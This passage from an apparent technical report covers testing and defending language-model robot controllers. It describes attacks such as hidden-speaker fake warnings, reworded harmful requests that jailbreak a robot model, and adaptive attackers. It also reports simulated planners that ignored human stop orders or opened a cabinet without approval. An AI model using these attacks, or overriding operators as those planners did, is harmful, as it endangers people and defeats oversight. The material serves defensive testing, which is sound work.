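The researchers wrote seven system prompts, including an undefended baseline. The table shows average results across the four models for the five most effective warnings. Disruption includes hard stops, false alerts to people, and replies in which the model acknowledges the warning instead of continuing its task.

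| What the prompt told the model | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio (baseline) | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the picture | 31% | 50% |
| Be cautious and ask the operator, but don't stop | 24% | 53% |
| Work through four checks before stopping | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore all audio | 12% | 41% |
| Wait for three consistent signals in five seconds | 9% | 41% |

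The registered-voice rule barely helped, because the model receives only text and can't recognise a voice. Telling the models to ignore audio greatly reduced hard stops, but each of the four then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings, and GPT-5-Nano responded to only 0.6%. A robot with that instruction would probably keep moving if someone shouted that it was about to hit a child.

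The averages combine very different results from individual models. With the same prompt, Gemini's disruption rate was 5% and Qwen's was 98%, mostly from acknowledgements. Qwen also did this without an attack, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how often, so it is unclear how much of the 98% the attack caused.

The way speech reached the model mattered too. Steinberg and Gal compared three deployment modes:

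- The operator's speech and all other speech arrive in one transcript.
- Software labels each speaker as verified or unknown.
- The operator types, and the transcript contains only surrounding speech.

Across all 15 warnings and seven prompts, the third mode had a hard-stop rate of 2% to 4%, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 14% for the other two modes. A separate channel for the operator reduces hard stops but doesn't eliminate them.

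In a test with six of the warnings, using two different warnings instead of one raised the hard-stop rate from 38% to 66% for InternVL and from 65% to 97% for GPT-5-Nano. Repeating the same warning had no consistent effect. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence, although both can come from the same hidden speaker. A version of Qwen with its safety training removed stopped about as often as the original, so using a less cautious model doesn't solve the problem either.

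The researchers recommend treating audio as an untrusted input and not relying on the language model alone to judge whether a warning is real. Other software could check the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches the model, or a separate classifier could assess the warning. Hardware interlocks would protect people in either case. They tested none of these remedies.

The drawback of a voice check is that the person who notices the danger may be a visitor. It may be better to use a fixed rule that lets anyone's warning trigger a short pause in a suitable safe state while sensors look for the hazard. If the warnings continue and the sensors find nothing, the robot can ask a member of staff. This limits what an attacker gains from each warning, but it also needs testing.

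### What a false stop costs

A monitor that reacts to weaker evidence misses fewer hazards but stops the robot more often when there is no hazard. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 trips a year and meets a hazard on ten of them. A sensitive setting catches 99% of the hazards and stops needlessly on 4% of the other trips, while a tolerant setting catches 80% and stops needlessly on 0.5%.

The expected cost is

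cost = false stops × F + missed hazards × M

where F is the cost of one false stop and M is the cost of one missed hazard. The sensitive setting produces about 400 false stops and 0.1 missed hazards a year, and the tolerant one about 50 and 2. With an illustrative M of €50,000, the yearly costs are:

| Robot | F | Sensitive setting | Tolerant setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | €5 | €7,000 | €100,250 |
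| Urgent medicine, robot only stops | €2,000 | €805,000 | €200,000 |
| Urgent medicine, robot stops and calls a nurse | €20 | €13,000 | €101,000 |

The tolerant setting causes less harm overall only in the second row. Calling a nurse makes each false stop much less harmful, so the hospital can use the sensitive setting and catch more real hazards.

The same costs give a threshold for a single alarm. If p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, stopping is cheaper when

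p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 0.01% for the warehouse robot, 3.8% for the medicine robot that only stops, and 0.04% for the one that calls a nurse.

An attacker can distort this calculation by controlling the number of false alarms. Twenty a day from a hidden speaker, at €20 each, would cost the hospital another €146,000 a year, and the tolerant setting might look cheaper again. But the hospital would miss more real hazards with that setting, so it should find the speaker or block the channel instead. The calculation applies only to the additional software checks. An owner can't use it to weaken a safety function that the law or the risk assessment requires.

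### Who may restart the robot

Some stops, such as those of Nav2's Collision Monitor, end automatically once the way is clear. An emergency stop must be latched, meaning it lasts until someone resets it, because a person who has left the scanner's view may be kneeling behind the robot.

The humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* stops when someone presses the emergency button or interrupts a light curtain. To reset it, an operator must release the button or clear the area, and then acknowledge the stop on a control panel. The reset should be done by someone who can see the robot's surroundings and knows why it stopped, and the language-model agent should never be able to do it.

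Software can do much of this on some robots. ROS's *Dashboard client* describes services that dismiss a protective stop on a Universal Robots arm, restart its safety system after a fault and release its brakes. The documentation makes the user responsible for resolving the cause of a protective stop before dismissing it. According to ROS, a helper node that runs by default can start the robot, release its brakes and restart its program through a single action call.

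These functions need the arm's remote control mode, which the owner must explicitly enable, according to the ROS documentation. If that mode is on, an agent with general access to services could follow a hidden instruction to dismiss a stop. The owner should use SROS2 permissions to keep the agent away from the services and the helper's action.

After a reset, the robot also can't always carry on where it stopped. The driver for these arms can continue a trajectory after an emergency stop, according to its ROS feature list, but someone may have moved the box in the meantime. *Physical AI* distinguishes between removing the immediate danger, restoring the conditions for the task and resuming it. An arm that has set its box down has only removed the immediate danger.

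### When nobody knows whether the action worked

Suppose an arm is adding a dose of medicine to a cup when the connection fails. If the dose was already added, repeating the action gives the patient two doses. If it wasn't, stopping leaves the patient with none. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no controller can guarantee a correct result in both cases if it can't tell them apart. The controller needs more information, for example from a scale under the cup.

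ADF-EA is an execution system from Huawei that sits between an agent and its devices. Each device function has a contract that states when the agent may use it, what it should achieve, what evidence would confirm the result, and what may happen after an interruption. A reply that the device received the command doesn't count as evidence that the action worked.

The system keeps a record of every result and uses it to decide what the agent may do next. In one of the paper's examples, a robot opens a cabinet, puts an object inside and closes the door:

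| What the evidence shows | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The cabinet didn't open | Try again, if the contract allows it and retries remain |
| The cabinet opened but has since closed, and the object is still outside | Open it again |
| The cabinet is still open | Continue, but not repeat the opening |
| Nobody knows whether the object is inside | Look again or stop, but not repeat the placement |

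The agent can revise its plan at any time, but the unknown result and the number of attempts left stay on record. Putting the same action in a new plan therefore doesn't give the agent an extra attempt.

Li and colleagues compared ADF-EA with their own reproductions of two published methods, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls, and with unchecked direct calls. The test had 17 conditions, with faults such as missing or outdated evidence. In 14 of them, the task could be completed within the rules.

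| Method | Completed with proper evidence (of 14) | Stopped unnecessarily (of 14) | Improper repeats (all 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF-EA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolGate | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Verified Tool Calls | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| No checks | 11 | 0 | 10 |

ADF-EA avoided both kinds of error, but its developers chose the faults, and the 17 conditions were variations on three tasks with a very simple simulated device. None used a language model. In a separate test with six new task combinations, ADF-EA failed to start one because of a mapping error, while the other three methods completed all six.

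A DeepSeek model also controlled a simulated household robot in six runs. In three, the cabinet or box closed before the robot could put the object inside. ADF-EA allowed the agent to reopen it, and all three tasks succeeded. In the other three, the robot put the object inside, but the system received no evidence that it had. ADF-EA blocked four attempts to repeat the placement, and the agent eventually stopped trying, leaving the door or lid open. One of the objects was a roll of toilet paper, and leaving that task unfinished would be a minor nuisance. If an arm stopped after adding medicine to a cup, someone would have to check the dose before the patient drank it.

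## How can a safety gate be tested?

A test has to include ordinary work as well as attacks, because a gate that blocks every command stops every attack but also prevents the robot from doing its job. The test also needs enough trials to distinguish a good gate from one that did well by chance.

### Five separate measurements

Take the hospital robot that must carry package P1 to Station 101 by 14:30. A tester needs five measurements:

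| Measurement | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions executed | Trials in which the robot did something dangerous ÷ all trials | It drives into someone |
| Unauthorised actions executed | Trials in which it did something outside its mission ÷ all trials | It takes P1 to Station 103 |
| Useful tasks completed | Legitimate tasks finished correctly ÷ legitimate tasks requested | P1 reaches Station 101 in time |
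| False blocks | Legitimate commands blocked ÷ legitimate commands sent | The gate refuses the trip to Station 101 |
| Added delay | Time from command to movement with the gate, minus the time without it | The robot sets off 0.2 seconds later |

None of these can replace another. A robot can drop the package even though the gate blocked nothing, or do something dangerous and still finish the job. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of software agents without robots, 97% of the unsafe runs still completed the task (4,344 of 4,461).

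*SayDo* (2026), which puts language models in control of a simulated robot, checks for unsafe states throughout each run, not only at the end. It counts safe completions separately from refusals and questions. It also records how often a model that first refused a dangerous task complies when the operator insists.

Some test commands should go straight to the gate. If they all pass through a language model first, a cautious model will refuse many of the attacks, and the gate will have little to check.

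Tests should report more than the gate's average delay, because a few checks can take much longer. Suppose 98 of 100 checks take 10 milliseconds and the other two take two seconds. A robot already moving at 1 m/s travels about 5 cm during the average delay of about 50 milliseconds, but 2 m during a slow check. Chepuri and Srivastava propose reporting the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles, both in normal work and while an attacker keeps triggering rejections. In this example, the median is 10 milliseconds and the 99th percentile is two seconds.

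### Why a single score can mislead

If a test contains 90 attacks and 10 legitimate commands, a gate that blocks everything is 90% accurate. Averaging its accuracy on attacks (100%) and on legitimate commands (0%) lowers the score to 50%, which is still too high for a gate that never lets the robot move.

Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, use the harmonic mean instead. If S is the share of attacks blocked and U is the share of legitimate requests accepted, then

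score = 2SU / (S + U)

Chepuri and Srivastava use the same formula, which gives a score of zero if the robot accepts no legitimate requests. A gate that blocks 95% of attacks and accepts 80% of legitimate requests scores about 87%. A gate with these two rates swapped gets the same score but lets through four times as many attacks, so anyone choosing between the two needs to see S and U.

### How much do 20 clean trials prove?

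The text filter in *RIPA* blocked none of 20 harmless commands. That doesn't mean its rate of false blocks is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false blocks in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table shows what this could mean for a robot that does 50 jobs a day, with one command per job.

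| Harmless commands tested, none blocked | Highest plausible rate of false blocks | Needless stops per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 7 |
| 100 | 3% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.5 |

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. Intervals that allow for error in both directions are slightly wider. The Wilson method, which Chepuri and Srivastava use, gives about 16% for 20 trials and 4% for 100.

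The same reasoning applies to an attack that succeeds in every run. An early result in *RIPA* had one attack succeeding in five out of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

Running more trials doesn't help if the gate can't fail the test. ROSClaw's interception rate, for example, had to be 100% because Cardenas and colleagues counted only blocked commands as violations.

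### Repeated prompts and attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that each trial is a new draw from the commands the robot will meet. Running the same prompt 100 times breaks that assumption, especially if the model always gives its most likely answer. The repeats can show how often the model's service times out or gives a different answer to that prompt, but not how the gate handles other wording.

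The 58 successes in Dorzhiev's 570 trials of disguised attacks all came from two of the 19 texts. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 8% to 13%. Counting each text once gives 2 successes in 19, with an interval of 3% to 31%. The 19 texts aren't a random sample of what attackers might write, so even the wider interval may not hold for other attacks. Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs for a stable estimate, but running 100 different texts a few times each would be a more informative test of a gate than running one text 100 times.

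A real attacker doesn't choose at random either. They try different wordings until one works. If each new wording has a 10% chance of getting past the gate, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

An adaptive attack therefore needs its own test, and the tester should state the number of attempts and what the attacker can see. In the adaptive test by Chepuri and Srivastava, the attacking model received the robot model's replies but not the gate's rules or its detailed reasons for rejecting a command. The adaptive attack got Claude Haiku 4.5 to change the destination in one of ten trials, which the fixed attack text never did. But the fixed text worked more often overall against Qwen2.5 7B, so a tester should run both kinds of attack.

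That attacker adapted to the model. A test of the gate should also show the attacker which commands the gate blocks and why. This is realistic if the robot repeats the gate's explanation to whoever gave the command.

### What three benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing systems. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether household agents refuse dangerous tasks. *RoboJailBench* tests jailbreaks and defences on still images. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots stay within their permissions when something goes wrong or a person intervenes.

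| | *SafeAgentBench* | *RoboJailBench* | *EmbodiedGovBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 450 hazardous and 300 safe tasks | 590 images, each with a harmful and a harmless request | 125 scenarios |
| Main metrics | Refusals; hazardous and safe tasks completed | Attack success; harmless requests accepted; their combined score | Unauthorised actions, recovery, response to people, record-keeping; tasks completed |
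| What moves | A simulated robot | Nothing | A simulated robot |
| Commands reach a real robot through ROS 2 | No | No | No |

Yin and colleagues compared nine agent designs, mostly using GPT-4, and gave none of them safety instructions. The most cautious design refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks, and most designs refused none. One design, CoELA, looked safer only because it was bad at planning. It completed just 16% of these tasks but refused none of them.

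The safe tasks help distinguish caution from incompetence. If an agent completes a share θ of safe tasks and recognises the danger in a share α of the hazardous tasks it doesn't refuse, it should complete θ(1 − α) of those hazardous tasks, assuming both kinds of task are equally difficult. Suppose an agent refuses nothing and completes 50% of the safe tasks and 40% of the hazardous ones. Then α is 0.2, and the agent failed 10% of the hazardous tasks deliberately and another 50% because of poor planning. By this method, every design refused or deliberately failed at most about a quarter of the hazardous tasks.

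Refusal rates also depended on how the tasks were worded. One design refused 48% of the most abstract hazardous instructions, such as "Causing harm to property", but only 19% of the most concrete ones. A test that uses only abstract instructions will therefore make an agent look more cautious than it is. Yin and colleagues also tried a gate in which GPT-4 checked each step before the robot carried it out. The gate blocked some hazardous actions but also stopped many safe tasks.

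Scoring is another source of error. One design completed 54% of the hazardous tasks when scored by the state of the simulated objects, and 69% when GPT-4 judged the plans. The simulator can miss a result such as a wet floor, and a plan that looks correct to GPT-4 may fail when the robot tries it.

In *RoboJailBench*, the model receives a picture and a request and answers "okay" or "deny". Without an attack, five recent models refused 88% to 98% of harmful requests and accepted 95% to 99% of harmless ones. These refusal rates are far higher than those in *SafeAgentBench*, partly because the models are newer. Asking a model for a verdict instead of a plan probably also makes it more likely to refuse.

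Yeke and colleagues then attacked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots. Rewording harmful requests to sound harmless succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases on four of the six datasets, and in 29% to 37% on the other two.

On the dataset Yeke and colleagues designed to cover all 18 of their harm categories, RoboGuard scored 79% and accepted every harmless request. It reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31%, but the reworded requests worked 94% of the time with or without it. The combined score looks respectable because it averages four attacks, two of which rarely worked even without RoboGuard. An attacker would choose the most successful attack, so a report should include the result for that attack. Yeke and colleagues also found that RoboGuard sometimes lost words such as "violently" when it translated a request into robot functions.

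*EmbodiedGovBench* comes closest to testing authorisation. In one example, a robot has to fetch a mug that it can't see, and it isn't allowed to open a cabinet without a supervisor's approval. A robot that opens the cabinet anyway completes the task but commits an unauthorised action.

The planner with permission checks scored 0.94 out of 1 and completed 70% of its tasks, while a planner built only to complete tasks scored 0.58 and completed 90%. The score doesn't include task completion, which Qin and colleagues report separately. They have a rule against rewarding a robot that refuses everything, but a robot that never moved would still get full marks on the quarter of the score that depends only on avoiding forbidden actions.

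Task completion can also be the wrong goal. In 25 of the scenarios, a person told the robot to stop or change what it was doing. The task-only planner ignored all of these orders and completed 100% of its tasks, while the planner with permission checks obeyed them all and completed 52%. All four planners were simplified simulations. The researchers also gave the winning planner checks that matched what the benchmark measures, so its score is weak evidence of how a real product would perform.

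### Testing the robot itself

Cardenas and colleagues tested real robots through ROS 2. They scored tasks using the log of ROS 2 calls and the robot's own estimate of its position. But another robot will have different topics, drivers and brakes, so its developer has to repeat the tests.

In the *Proposal* thread, a practitioner suggests a conformance harness, a reusable set of tests for limits enforced close to the motors. It would send malformed messages and log delays and how often the interface got stuck. Another practitioner replies that it should also test second command paths, failed components and heavy load, and report the violation rate when nothing is interfering with the robot. Both posts are opinions, not research findings, but they are a sensible basis for a test plan.

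On the example robot from the SROS2 section, with a gate checking the agent's goals, the tests could run in this order:

1. **Schema fuzzing.** Fuzzing means sending a program large numbers of random or altered inputs to find crashes and other faults. The tester sends the gate missing fields, infinite numbers, negative speeds and very long text. The gate must neither crash nor let an invalid command through. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, describes ROS fuzzers that also vary the timing of inputs and cover several nodes.
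2. **A second command path.** Using the agent's credentials, the tester tries to publish velocities, change parameters and switch controllers. Every attempt should fail. A goal the gate forbids should also produce a proper rejection, because Paltrinieri and Ferrando point out that a client whose request simply disappears will keep waiting for a reply.
3. **A dead or slow monitor.** The tester kills the monitor during a drive, then repeats the test with the monitor paused or the computer overloaded. The robot should stop within the base controller's timeout plus its braking time.
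4. **False sensor data.** In *ROS Help Desk* (2025), a node placed between the sensors and the other programs corrupts, drops or delays laser and camera messages. The important case for a monitor is a scan that shows free space where there is a wall.
5. **Simulation.** The complete software runs whole missions, with hostile signs and people who step into the robot's path. The tester can repeat these thousands of times without hurting anyone and record all five measurements.
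6. **Hardware in the loop.** The robot's real computer and motor controllers run with simulated surroundings. This can reveal delays that don't occur on a fast desktop computer.
7. **Measured stopping distance.** The real robot drives at its highest permitted speed, with its heaviest load and on the most slippery floor it will use, towards a soft obstacle.

According to a reply in the *Proposal* thread, a test suite that passes with the supervisor killed "is measuring nothing". This can easily happen with a well-designed robot, because a robot that stops when its supervisor dies breaks no speed limits, and a suite that checks only for violations will pass. The suite therefore also needs permitted movements that must succeed, since these will fail when the supervisor is dead.

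The fault-injection module in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025), built for a racing car, passes messages on unchanged until someone turns a fault on, so testers can easily measure the violation rate without a fault. If the robot exceeds its speed limit in 2% of normal runs and 3% of runs with false sensor data, most of the violations in the runs with false data would have happened without it. On a robot with SROS2, the module needs permission to publish sensor data, so the owner must remove its credentials after the test.

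The tests also have to use the same gate that will run on the robot. Dorzhiev first tested a simplified copy of his filter and found that 52.6% of disguised attacks got through, compared with 10.2% for the real filter. A simplified copy could also have made the filter look better than it was.

For the final test, the tester should measure the stopping distance with a tape or an external camera, because a wrong wheel radius or a skid would distort the robot's own estimate. If the calculated stopping distance is 0.6 m but the longest measured stop is 0.8 m, the monitor's zone has to allow for at least 0.8 m. If 59 independent stops all stay within the allowed distance, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of stops under those conditions would exceed that distance.

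Testing can't establish the much lower failure rates required of safety hardware. To show by testing alone that a safety function meets performance level d (fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours), one robot would have to run for about three million hours (more than 340 years) without such a failure.
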